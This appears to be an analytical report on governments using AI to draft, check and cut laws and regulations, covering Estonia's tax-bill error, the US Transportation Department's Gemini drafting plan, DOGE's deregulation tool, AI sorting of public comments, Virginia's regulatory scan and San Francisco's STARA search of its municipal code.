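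Reviewing the findings may still be worthwhile. An official who spent half an hour on each bill's findings would need 51 hours for all 102 bills, and even a few hundred hours would cost far less than the €3.5 million in tax that the state could not demand. The calculation is different for the House lawyers because someone has to repair a bad draft, whereas an official can discard a checker's bad suggestion. But people stop reading warnings that are nearly always trivial, and an official who had already seen many of them might well have dismissed "skill games" as pedantic.

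Ilves says officials told him they had used the tool to find and fix mistakes in other bills. A list of those mistakes, with the time spent looking for them, would show whether the tool works outside a demonstration. The publicity led the prime minister, Kristen Michal, to urge parliament to adopt AI checks.

A simple text comparison, which needs no language model, might also have caught the error. The wrong words were added in September, removed in November and restored at second reading, so comparing the last two versions would have shown "skill games" as an insertion. Somebody would still have had to ask why the words were there. The finance minister said that the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval, which made such mistakes more likely, so there may have been fewer people than usual to raise the question.

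The mistake had outsized consequences because courts and officials have to apply a statute as written. Everyone agreed on what parliament had meant to tax, but the companies owed nothing until parliament changed the statute's wording.

### Tools that parliaments run

Several parliaments now have their own AI tools, mostly for reading and sorting text. Stokel-Walker describes the following projects but gives no measured results for any of them.

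| Legislature | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| Italian Senate | Groups similar amendments, finds overlaps and flags possible filibusters |
| Italian Chamber of Deputies (GENAI4LEX-B) | Summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards |
| Brazilian Chamber of Deputies (Ulysses) | Analyses and classifies legislative material, with an internal chat tool |
| New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office | Drafts notes that explain each clause of a bill, so far only as a proof of concept |

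The Italian Senate's tool groups amendments by similarity. Opponents of a bill can delay it by filing huge numbers of nearly identical amendments, because staff have to work out which ones differ in substance. Grouping them is a good way to start, but nearly identical texts can have very different legal effects. A clause that taxes "skill games" and one that taxes "skill games and games of chance" would probably end up in the same group. Staff therefore need to see the exact differences within each group, which ordinary comparison software can show. A useful evaluation would count how many amendments with a distinct legal effect the tool had placed in a group of supposed duplicates.

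Checking a bill against drafting standards, as GENAI4LEX-B does, is probably the safest of these uses. The standards are written down, the tool can cite the relevant one with each warning, and a drafter can quickly reject a bad warning. Brazil has gone further by making it easier for parliamentary staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT directly, alongside Ulysses. This gives staff more capable tools but makes the chamber's experience harder to evaluate, because they can use a general chatbot for anything from a translation to an entire bill.

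New Zealand's experiment could remove a check on drafting errors, even though the notes only explain the law and don't change it. A person who knows what the minister wants may write "this clause taxes all online gambling" when the clause taxes only skill games, and a colleague or an AI checker may notice the mismatch. A model that works only from the clause will write that it taxes skill games, so the note will be accurate but won't show that the clause differs from what the minister wants. The drafters could avoid this by also giving the model the policy instructions and asking it to point out where the clause departs from them. They tied their trial explicitly to concerns about over-reliance and about control of their data.

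Few rules yet govern how members themselves may use AI. McQue found no US rules that limit the use of AI to write laws or require a human to draft them. In November 2026 Roberta Metsola, president of the European Parliament, told members not to rely on AI when drafting laws, and the parliament is preparing rules on its use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*. A ban would be hard to enforce because nobody can reliably tell whether AI wrote a clause. Requiring members to say where a draft came from would be more practical, and the lawyers would know which citations to check first.

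## Drafting federal rules: the US Department of Transportation and Gemini

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Google's Gemini model to write most of the text of its regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals, so a mistake like Estonia's could kill people rather than reduce tax revenue.

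The plan's supporters want faster rulemaking, but a rule also has to withstand review in court. Judges examine the agency's written reasons, which the department seemed especially willing to have the model write.

### The plan and the evidence for it

More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed keywords into Gemini and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. He said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. One employee concluded that the job would be to "proofread this machine product".

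At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone." He set a target of 30 days for taking a rule from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. He thought this was possible because Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

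ProPublica based its report on department records and on interviews with six staff members who asked not to be named. The evidence is stronger for some claims than for others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The department was offering rule writers "exciting new AI tools" | Message from a department lawyer, Daniel Cohen |
| The 30-day target, the 20-minute draft and "good enough" | Account of the January meeting, from notes ProPublica reviewed |
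| Gemini can do 80 to 90 percent of the work | One attendee's memory of the demonstration |
| Gemini can produce a proposed rule in minutes or seconds | Two staff members' memories |
| The presenter was not very worried about fabrications | Three attendees' memories |
| The demonstration draft lacked the text of the regulation itself | One staff member's memory |
| AI had already drafted an unpublished aviation rule | One staff member who had heard about it in a briefing |
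| The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys | Federal data |

Meeting notes can be wrong, but neither the department nor Zerzan responded when ProPublica asked about them. The department's ambition is therefore fairly well documented, but the claims about what Gemini can do come from people's memories of a sales pitch. The department has not published a test that supports those claims.

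The plan may also be smaller than Zerzan suggested. He called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies. One of them thought the claim was "very much a marketing thing".

### What the demonstration left out

A proposed rule has two main parts. The preamble describes the problem, the evidence, the agency's reasons and the expected costs. The regulatory text contains the words that will go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which people then have to obey. Gemini's draft appeared to have a preamble but no regulatory text.

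Gemini could probably have written the text if the presenter had asked, so the omission doesn't reveal much about the model, but it suggests that the presenter had an odd idea of what rule writers do. Rule writers have to decide, for example, whether a brake standard covers trailers or only the vehicles that pull them, which a list of keywords leaves undecided.

One staff member recalled the presenter calling most of a preamble's content "word salad". He had a point about the stock passages on matters such as paperwork and small businesses, which a model can fill in quickly and a lawyer can compare with a template. But the preamble also contains the reasons for the rule, which a court will read if somebody challenges it.

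The staff losses, about 7 percent of the department, give managers a good reason to want a drafting tool but leave fewer people who can tell whether its drafts are right. Mike Horton, who was the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". He said the department had not been planning it when he left.

### The case for speed

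The best argument for the plan is that slow rulemaking also hurts people. The Transportation rules in GAO's sample took just over three years on average. If a brake rule would prevent 20 deaths a year, each year of delay leads to 20 more deaths, and a good-enough rule now could save more people than an excellent one in 2029. A proposed rule is also a draft, so the public can point out mistakes before it binds anyone.

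The 30-day target would shorten rulemaking considerably if the department could meet it. A rule might take 36 months, including 18 before the department publishes the proposal. White House review takes about two and a half of those 18, which leaves 15.5 months to get from idea to draft. Reducing that to one month would cut the total to 21.5 months, making the process about 1.7 times as fast.

However, a 20-minute draft does very little to achieve this, because drafting is only part of the early work. Gemini can't run a crash test or settle an argument between two offices. The department could still meet the target by skipping some of the other work, and using a model makes this tempting because the document would look much the same without it.

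Suppose that losing in court sends the department back to the start and adds another 36 months. The fast route saves 14.5 months, so it is quicker on average unless it raises the chance of losing by more than 40 percentage points (14.5/36). Judged only by time, "good enough" is less reckless than it sounds. But this calculation leaves out the harm a bad safety rule could do if it takes effect and nobody sues. Horton told ProPublica that "going fast and breaking things means people are going to get hurt."

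### What courts ask of a rule

The leading case on arbitrary-and-capricious review involved the same department. In 1981 its road safety agency rescinded a requirement for new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency reasoned that the requirement might save few lives because carmakers planned to fit mostly belts that people could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

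*State Farm* requires an agency to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. A rule fails if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence; or
- made a decision too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Under a second precedent, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges the agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during a reorganisation. The Supreme Court found that the commission's stated legal ground was wrong and refused to uphold the decision on any other. The commission then reached the same result for better reasons, which the Court upheld in 1947. So an agency can often reach the result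 it wants eventually, but its lawyers can't make up for a weak preamble by supplying new reasons during the lawsuit.

The agency also has to answer significant comments, roughly those that would be a reason to change the rule if they were right. One such comment counts for more in court than 10,000 letters that only support or oppose the rule. Judges are supposed to give agencies considerable leeway on all of this, but they often comb through rules for errors of fact and logic, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* by Jordan Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the legal policy group Governing for Impact.

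### How an AI-written justification could fail

Suppose the department wants to let pipeline companies inspect a type of gas valve every two years instead of every year. An official asks a model for a justification, and it writes that the change will save companies $40 million a year, that research shows no increase in leaks, that the department considered the alternatives and found none better, and that most commenters supported the change.

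The department's own files list 10,000 valves and a cost of $2,000 per inspection. Inspecting every valve once a year therefore costs $20 million, and halving the number of inspections saves $10 million a year. The $40 million figure contradicts this evidence, which is one of the faults listed in *State Farm*.

One of the two studies the model cites doesn't exist, and the other is about water mains. Before the hearing, the department's lawyers find a real study of gas valves that supports the claim. But under *Chenery*, the court can't uphold the rule on evidence the department had not relied on.

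A state regulator had suggested keeping yearly inspections for valves more than 30 years old, but the model's sentence about alternatives doesn't mention age. This omission looks a lot like the missing airbags. Finally, 900 of the 1,000 commenters did support the change, but an engineer who opposed it sent data in which leaks doubled in the second year after an inspection. The department has to answer the engineer's objection, and it can't do that by citing the number of supporters.

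An official who checked the four claims against the files would have caught all of these problems. A tired person could have made the same mistakes, but a person who has no study to cite usually notices while writing the sentence, whereas the model makes up something plausible.

It may be just as worrying if the official gives the model the correct figures and the two overlooked comments, asks it to try again, and gets a version that satisfies a court. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that AI may bring better-looking justifications instead of better decisions unless agencies' incentives change. The new preamble might contain a sound paragraph rejecting the age-based alternative, even though nobody at the department had considered that alternative before choosing the policy. A judge would have trouble discovering this, because courts are reluctant to investigate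 what officials were thinking.

Some critics expect courts to object to the model itself. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* quotes Lauren McFerran, who runs the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute, as saying judges may struggle to review a "black box" whose steps nobody can follow. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that a model might rely on a factor the law forbids without the agency knowing. This objection is serious if the model chooses the policy, but weaker if an official chooses it and the model writes up the reasons, because a judge can test those reasons as usual and can't see inside an official's mind either.

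### Whether an AI-drafted rule has reached the courts

No court appears to have struck down a federal regulation because AI drafted it. It is unclear whether the department ever published the aviation rule that the staff member described to ProPublica, or any other rule drafted this way.

The lack of cases isn't very reassuring, because challengers don't know which rules to challenge. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, says that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings and that the text can pass for human writing (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Courts normally presume that officials have done their jobs properly unless a challenger has evidence to the contrary. Dooling argues that this was acceptable when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing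 of their own rules, but that contractors had already weakened that assumption and AI undermines it completely.

The closest case so far concerns grants. In 2026 the health department required organisations receiving federal money to prevent teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy", and its funding notices cited seven articles in support. Two appeared to be invented, and three were never published in the journals named, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). In August Judge Christopher Cooper called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and found the new policy likely arbitrary and capricious. His *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocks the department from carrying out the policy until the final ruling, though it did not grant everything the plaintiffs requested.

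Techdirt's headline goes further than Judge Cooper, who remarked on what the citations looked like but apparently did not find that the department had used AI. A lawyer for the plaintiffs supplied the count of bad citations, as Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) explains. Cooper also faulted the department for imposing criteria it had not explained, so the citations may not have decided the matter.

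The case still matters for AI-drafted rules because the plaintiffs only had to look for the articles, not prove who or what wrote the notices. Dooling's information gap is a bigger problem for faults that a library search can't reveal, such as a failure to consider an alternative.

### DOGE's tool for cutting regulations

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, went further in a leaked presentation that the Washington Post reported on in July 2025. It proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. "Writing is automated," the presentation said, according to ProPublica. Attorneys would edit the software's output.

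The tool, SweetREX, is named after its creator, an undergraduate economics student, and runs mainly on Gemini. Skerry (2026) says in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, that it looks for sections of regulations that no statute requires. Public Citizen adds that the tool could draft the proposal to repeal them, analyse the public comments and write the final rule, with as much or as little human oversight as the agency wants. Virginia has also mandated an AI review of its regulations.

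DOGE reportedly used SweetREX to review more than 1,000 sections of the housing department's regulations and to write all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Notice & Comment took both claims from press reports, and neither includes an error rate. The tool was still in development in August 2025, according to Skerry.

Staff could disagree with the AI tool's recommendations, but they had to justify each disagreement in writing. This makes automation bias worse, because agreeing takes less work than objecting. DOGE could instead have asked for a written reason for every repeal, which the agency will need anyway if somebody sues.

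A repeal has to pass the same legal test as a new rule, so an agency cannot justify one just by showing that no statute requires the rule. No statute specifically required airbags in 1981, and the department still lost in *State Farm*. An agency has to explain why the public is better off without the rule, which means finding out what the rule does. Searching for statutory wording can be a useful first step, but most of the work comes afterwards.

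Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued the housing department and three other federal bodies in October 2025 after they failed to hand over records about AI and deregulation. It wants the guidance on analysing comments, the instructions to staff, and everything officials typed into the AI systems and got back. Skerry reports that the case was unresolved in May 2026. Democracy Forward has brought a separate suit that covers the housing department's use of AI to propose repeals.

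The prompts would probably be the most valuable of these records, because an official who asks "why is this rule unnecessary?" will get a different answer from one who asks whether it is unnecessary. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts how DOGE's prompt to ChatGPT became evidence against the government in the May 2026 ruling on cancelled humanities grants.

### Which agencies sort comments with AI

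Sorting public comments is an older and more modest use of AI. According to Government Executive, Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. He said software can do that quickly and "rather effectively".

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Both examples come from a Bloomberg report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

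Other agencies have more plans than results. EPA has been developing a sorting tool, but National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reviewed the 82 AI uses in the agency's inventory and found EPA's practical adoption of AI "much more aspirational than real". The director of the federal personnel office has suggested using AI to summarise comments.

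It is not known whether the Education Department uses AI to review and answer comments. Student Defense, a legal group, sued the department for records that would settle the question. The suit concerns the department's "alleged use" of AI, but the complaint says only that agencies "may use" it in this way (Student Defense, 2025). The group later sued over more records requests, two of them about rulemaking (Student Defense, 2026). The department had not replied after about three months, although the legal deadline is 20 working days.

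Sentiment labels are a strange priority because they produce a tally of supporters and opponents, which the law does not require and forged letters can distort. They would reduce the engineer's comment in the valve example to one "oppose" among a hundred. Britain's Consult at least lists the points people make.

Sorting comments with AI also makes it easy for officials to exclude unwelcome ones. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told the same panel as Coglianese that officials could instruct a tool to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. He did not claim that anyone had done so. Such an instruction would let the tool's operator capture the rulemaking process, and outsiders would not find out unless they saw the prompt.

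### When checking costs as much as the work

In a more general essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) proposes that agencies not use a model where checking its answer takes about as much effort as doing the analysis themselves, or more. For example, a lawyer can check whether a regulation fits one court decision by reading that decision, but checking that it fits every relevant precedent would require searching all the precedents again.

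In terms of the earlier formula, this means an agency shouldn't use a model when the net time saved is close to zero or negative.

Taken strictly, Ascher's principle rules out using AI to summarise public comments. Suppose a proposal attracts 10,000 comments and staff need two minutes to read each, or 333 hours in total. A model picks out 300 as significant and sets aside the other 9,700. Staff can read the 300 in ten hours and discard any that don't belong, but to be certain that the model has missed nothing, they also have to read the other 9,700, which takes 323 hours.

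Checking a random sample offers only limited protection. If staff read 500 of the 9,700 comments, which takes about 17 hours, and find nothing significant, they can be 95 percent confident that the model missed no more than about 0.6 percent, or 58 comments. Leaving even one of those unanswered can be enough to lose a case.

Ascher leaves the question open and suggests two tests that would take less work. An agency could run the model on comments from past rulemakings and compare its summaries with the agency's own analysis. It could also check whether the model's summary covers some comments the agency already considers significant. Both are worth doing, but the first may make the model look better than it is, because old comments and the agency's published replies could be in its training data. An agency's past analysis also includes only the points its readers noticed at the time.

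The strict reading seems too strict, though, because contractors who worked with scissors must have missed things too, and nobody demanded proof that they hadn't. A fairer test would compare how many significant comments the model and the staff each miss on the same set. No agency seems to have published such a comparison. In blind tests in Britain, the Consultation Analysis Tool found 75 percent of the themes that human analysts had found. That rate would be worrying for an American agency that has to defend its answers in court.

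Until an agency has that comparison, it could have experts read the long technical submissions in full, as the Independent Water Commission did. A model could group duplicates among the rest and suggest which to read first. This would save less time than a complete summary, but staff could check it with little effort.

The Transportation plan fares worse under this principle. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages. If an attorney can properly check 40 pages a day, a 300-page draft takes seven and a half working days to check, however quickly Gemini wrote it. Ascher argues that the capacity of staff to review should limit how much text an agency generates, which is nearly the opposite of flooding the zone. Skerry goes further, claiming that verifying an AI-built record would probably take longer than having experts build it. She offers no measurements, and the answer surely varies from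 rule to rule.

Ascher does see plenty of uses for models in rulemaking, such as reviewing literature, arguing against a proposal and improving the prose. He compares a model to a junior employee whose work a manager has to review. He also suggests asking the same question more than once and showing reviewers the prompts, so they can see whether someone steered the model towards the answer. On drafting, he repeats Dooling's warning that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

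### Proposed disclosure rules

A 2022 law already requires federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. The inventories list AI tools without naming the rules they were used on, so people can learn that the Department of Transportation sorts comments with AI, but not whether it did so for the rule that affects them.

Skerry's memo proposes that agencies disclose which AI system they used in a rulemaking, and when and how they used it, and that they label every document AI helped to produce. It also proposes public reports comparing AI systems with human alternatives. Public Citizen would prefer that agencies not use AI in rulemaking at all, and presents these proposals as a way to limit the harm.

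Goodwin and Salem want agencies and courts to know how a model was trained. They point out that the government mostly buys AI under a procedure for ordinary commercial goods, which gives it roughly the same terms as any other customer. They recommend that agencies negotiate individual contracts for AI that will support decisions, though they accept that this would be slower. In March 2026 the government's purchasing agency proposed a contract clause covering matters such as control of data and "ideological" output. Technology companies objected that the clause was too vague and threatened their intellectual property.

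H.R. 67, a bill that was still pending in Congress in May 2026, would mainly encourage agencies to use AI more. It would bring AI into their reviews of existing rules and add it to the tools they can use on mass comments. Public Citizen opposes the bill because the group expects the reviews to weaken rules and rarely strengthen them.

Of these ideas, disclosure for each rule would do most to close the gap that Dooling describes. But a label saying only that a model was used would soon become useless, because if every official uses a model for something, every rule will carry the label. The agency would do better to publish which sections a model drafted, the prompts, the documents it worked from and the name of the office that checked the result. Information about training seems less useful. If a judge wants to know why the preamble on gas valves ignores their age, learning that Gemini was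 trained on web forums won't help much, but the prompt might show that nobody mentioned age.

Agencies are unlikely to publish prompts voluntarily, because anything they disclose may help somebody sue them. Congress or the courts would probably have to require it.

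## Searching existing law for rules to cut: Virginia and San Francisco

Old rules stay in force until somebody finds and repeals them, and finding them is tedious. In 1982 the US Justice Department tried to count all federal crimes. After two years its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000, according to *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025).

A language model can search a legal code much faster than a person can, and two American governments have used one to look for rules to cut. Virginia used a startup's tool to search its state regulations as part of a drive to meet a numerical target for cuts. San Francisco worked with Stanford researchers and searched mainly for laws that require city departments to write reports. Far more is known about San Francisco's search, because the researchers published their method and the city's legislators argued over the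 results in public.

### Virginia's order

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed Executive Order 51 on 11 July 2025, launching a pilot that uses AI agents to scan the state's regulations and guidance documents. The tool flags places where a regulation contradicts the statute, repeats another rule or could be simpler, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) reports that a startup, Vulcan Technologies, supplies the tool. Vulcan says its platform can also draft proposed regulations with supporting citations, McQue reports.

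The order also affects the reviews that Virginia agencies must carry out every four years. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, agencies must use AI in reviews after 31 December 2025 to determine how far each regulation is authorised by statute, whether it duplicates or conflicts with other law, how it compares with rules in neighbouring states, and whether it could achieve the same purpose in fewer words.

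Agencies have four weeks to report the changes they plan, and two state offices oversee the pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*. So officials still decide which rules to change. But to meet that deadline, an agency with 1,000 flagged passages would have to decide on 50 of them every working day.

Sources differ on the size of the target. McQue describes a bid to cut regulation by one-third, while a headline listed in the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *Regulatory Modernization Headlines* puts it at 35 percent. Neither number appears in the governor's announcement. In it, the governor promised to help the few agencies that were struggling to reach an older goal of 25 percent and to find further cuts at the others.

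Virginia as a whole had already passed that older goal when Youngkin signed the order. Agencies had "streamlined" 26.8 percent of their requirements and removed 47.9 percent of the words in their guidance. Staff had done this by hand, line by line, so none of it resulted from the AI pilot.

### What counts as a requirement

*Regulatory Reduction*, from the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management, defines a requirement as any provision that obliges the public to do or not do something. One regulation can contain hundreds of requirements. An agency gets credit for a reduction whenever it eliminates a requirement that goes beyond what the state legislature mandates.

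Regulations often require people to follow a separate document, and this method counts every instruction in that document as a requirement. In June 2025 the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management (2025) announced that the state had passed the 25 percent mark because its energy department had eliminated one such document, which contained more than 6,600 requirements. The count doesn't show whether this relieved businesses of real work or whether nobody was following the document any more. It also gives a duty to fill in a form the same weight as a duty to test for a gas leak.

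In *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces Achieving 25% Reduction Target for Regulatory Requirements*, the Office of the Governor of Virginia also claimed that the changes save Virginians over $1.2 billion a year. A spokesman for the governor told Creitz (2025), in *Youngkin unleashes cutting-edge AI technology*, that each agency calculates its own savings. The evidence that meeting the target was worthwhile therefore comes from the agencies that had to meet it.

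Virginia does not appear to have published how many passages Vulcan's tool flagged, how many of the flags were wrong, or which rules changed as a result. It is also unclear whether the programme continued after Abigail Spanberger became governor in January 2026. On her first day, she signed an order giving agencies 90 days to propose budgetary, regulatory or policy changes that would lower the cost of things like housing and healthcare (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026). Agencies could use Vulcan's tool for that, but there is no public sign of whether they do.

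### How STARA searches a legal code

San Francisco's municipal code and its legislators' resolutions run to nearly 16 million words. To search them, the City Attorney's Office worked with Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which had built a system called the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA.

The software splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units, then combines or divides these into passages of roughly 1,000 words. The Stanford team found that passages under 100 words often gave the language model too little context, while those over 2,000 were too complex for it to handle reliably.

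Splitting a law into passages can hide what each one requires. One item in the US Code consists of little more than "any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" when certain agencies move into a new government corporation. By itself, the item requires nothing, but the sentence introducing the list it belongs to orders the president to send Congress a reorganisation plan covering each item. STARA attaches that sentence to the passage, along with the headings above it, the definitions of any terms defined elsewhere in the code, and later text that modifies it.

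The user then describes what to look for, and a language model expands the description into detailed criteria. The user can narrow the code to a few thousand candidates with keywords or have the model read everything. The model (Meta's Llama 3.3 in the published tests) goes through the candidates one at a time, labels each as relevant or irrelevant, explains the label, and extracts details such as who must report to whom. A typical AI research tool summarises only some of the relevant documents, so it is of little use to someone who needs every provision of a certain kind.

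### How accurate the search is

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three questions for which people had already compiled lists. None of the three covered San Francisco's reporting duties, so the scores are only a guide to how well STARA searched for those.

| Search | On the earlier list | New finds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
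| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

To measure precision, the team checked 50 randomly chosen results from each search. In the San Francisco search, 47 were correct, which is compatible with a true precision of about 84 to 98 percent.

Recall is the share of the earlier list that STARA also found, which probably makes STARA look better than it is. People often compile such lists by searching for keywords, and STARA can use keywords too, so both may miss the same oddly worded provisions. The Stanford team acknowledges this. In the two federal searches, the team also counted a section as found if STARA had spotted anything relevant in it. If a section required three reports and STARA found only one, the other two would not count as misses.

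The added context mainly improved precision. With only the raw text of the criminal statutes and basic instructions, the model still found 99 percent of the known crimes, but only 58 percent of its results were correct. The model was worse at describing the crimes it found. Even the full system got the offence, its severity and the penalty all correct for only 76 percent of sampled provisions, so a lawyer who relies on these details instead of reading the provision will sometimes be misled.

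General research tools did far worse on the same question. Google's Deep Research found 14 percent of the known crimes in the best of three runs, and OpenAI's found 4 percent. A specialised product from the legal publisher Westlaw found 7 percent and also invented 121 provisions. These were early versions, and the testers had built the competing tool, so the gap may be smaller today. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) also notes that STARA's scores came from searching one code at a time. They are weak evidence of how well it would make the comparisons between states that Virginia's order requires.

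STARA took 20 minutes and 86 cents' worth of computing to find San Francisco's commissions. The researchers estimated that a person would need 8 to 13.5 hours and about $3,000. That implies at least $220 an hour, which seems high for a city employee, and the 20 minutes do not include checking the results. A small trial with two city employees is more convincing. In about two hours each, they found 21 and 30 of the 35 commissions already known to be in one part of the code, so they also missed a good many.

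### Checking a result and checking for gaps

A search result is much easier to check than a draft or a summary. If STARA flags a section as requiring a yearly report on newspaper racks, a lawyer can read the section to see whether it does. STARA found 528 reporting duties in San Francisco. If each was in a separate 1,000-word passage, the lawyers had about 528,000 words to read instead of 16 million. Lawyers checked every result by hand, according to an AI-assisted case study from Apolitical, an online network for public servants.

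Other findings take more work to check, including some that Virginia's order calls for:

| What the tool reports | What a lawyer has to read |
|---|---|
| This provision requires a report | The provision and its definitions |
| These two rules duplicate each other | Both rules |
| This rule conflicts with a statute | The rule, the statute and any court decisions on them |
| No statute requires this rule | Every statute that might |
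| Neighbouring states have no such rule | The codes of those states |

The last two are claims that something does not exist, so no single passage can confirm them. The lawyer more or less has to repeat the search to check one. DOGE's deregulation tool had the same weakness because it looked for federal rules that no statute required.

Lawyers also can't tell what the tool missed by reading its results, and checking a sample of what it rejected is only a partial solution, as with public comments. If each passage were 1,000 words long, the tool would have rejected about 15,500 of them. If lawyers read 300 of those and found no reporting duty, the tool could still have missed about 155. The city announced that the tool had identified "all reports," but nobody could have known that.

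Searching for obsolete duties is one of the safer uses of AI in government because a miss does little harm. If the tool misses a forgotten duty to report on newspaper racks, the duty stays in the code and somebody can repeal it later. By contrast, an FDA reviewer whose tool misses a study of liver damage may help to approve a dangerous drug.

### From 528 duties to an ordinance

San Francisco could amend 488 of the 528 duties on the list by ordinance, according to the City Attorney's Office's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). Most of the others were in the city's charter, came from ballot measures or were already under revision. The office asked departments which of the 488 they still needed, then proposed deleting 140 and modifying 34. The remaining 314, or 64 percent, would stay as they were.

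Many of the deletions were hard to object to. The public works director still had to report every two years on newspaper racks, even though the city had removed them all. A rule more than 80 years old required quarterly reports from the Redevelopment Agency, which no longer exists.

City Attorney David Chiu announced the proposal in June 2025. It reached the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, a year later as a 362-page ordinance that also removed defunct funds and programmes. Mission Local (2026) reports that the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, who rarely comments on legislation, told a committee that the official summary left out some of the changes and that she and a colleague had trouble working out what others did. Supervisor Myrna Melgar took the ordinance home and "ran it through Claude", a different model from the one that had helped to produce it.

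Melgar agreed with most of the changes but asked whether the city should still track whether women are paid the same as men. An earlier ordinance had already removed the requirement she seems to have meant. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board took equal pay reports out of the ordinance for that reason. It also had to correct a section on transport because another ordinance had passed in 2026. The city's laws had changed while the proposal waited, and searching them again just before the vote would have taken little effort.

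The board postponed the vote for two weeks and unanimously restored several reports, including those on sexual harassment complaints and on small businesses the city helps. It also kept the requirement that police and prosecutors share domestic violence data with the Department on the Status of Women. The amended ordinance passed its first reading seven to four on 14 July 2026. It still reduced the city's audits of its own surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, over the objections of Supervisor Jackie Fielder, according to Mission Local (2026).

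The board gave final approval on 21 July. The decision eliminates about 140 reports, according to San Francisco Public Press. The original proposal gave the same number, though, and the supervisors later restored some reports, so the final total may differ. Figures on building, health, fire and planning violations will now appear yearly instead of quarterly.

More than thirteen months passed between the announcement and the final vote. According to Apolitical, the scan took minutes, and everything after it took about as long as it would have without AI. The tool may still have saved a lot of time. Reading 16 million words at 250 words a minute takes about 27 working weeks, or six months, and the city might never have begun such a review by hand. But a keyword search might have reduced the reading, so six months is probably the most the tool saved.

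A search tool can't speed up the repeal of a rule that everyone already knows about. The Federal Reserve has to send Congress a yearly report on obstacles to the circulation of dollar coins, although the government stopped making them for circulation in 2012. Surani and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve has recommended ending the requirement ever since, without success.

### How the question shapes the answer

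The results of a legal search depend on how its instructions define the target. San Francisco's own list of commissions and similar bodies had 134 entries, but only 111 of them met the definition that the City Attorney's Office wrote for STARA. A looser definition would have raised the city's official count.

The wording matters more when the question contains a judgement. Suppose a state regulation required nurseries to test the temperature of their hot water every month. A tool working through the questions in Virginia's order might correctly report that the statute mentions only "safe premises", that two neighbouring states have no such rule, and that the text could be a third shorter. An official reading this would see three reasons to cut the rule and none to keep it. Nobody asked the tool how many children the rule saves from scalding, and the answer probably isn't in the legal texts.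 If the tool had been told to find hazards that neighbouring states regulate and Virginia doesn't, it would have produced a list of rules to add.

Vulcan's other clients give some reason to pay attention to who writes the instructions. According to McQue, the company's users include DOGESC, a South Carolina political action committee that wants to cut state regulation. Such a group can legitimately use a search tool to make its case. But a government that adopts the same questions without adding its own lets someone else set the terms of the review, which is a mild form of capture.

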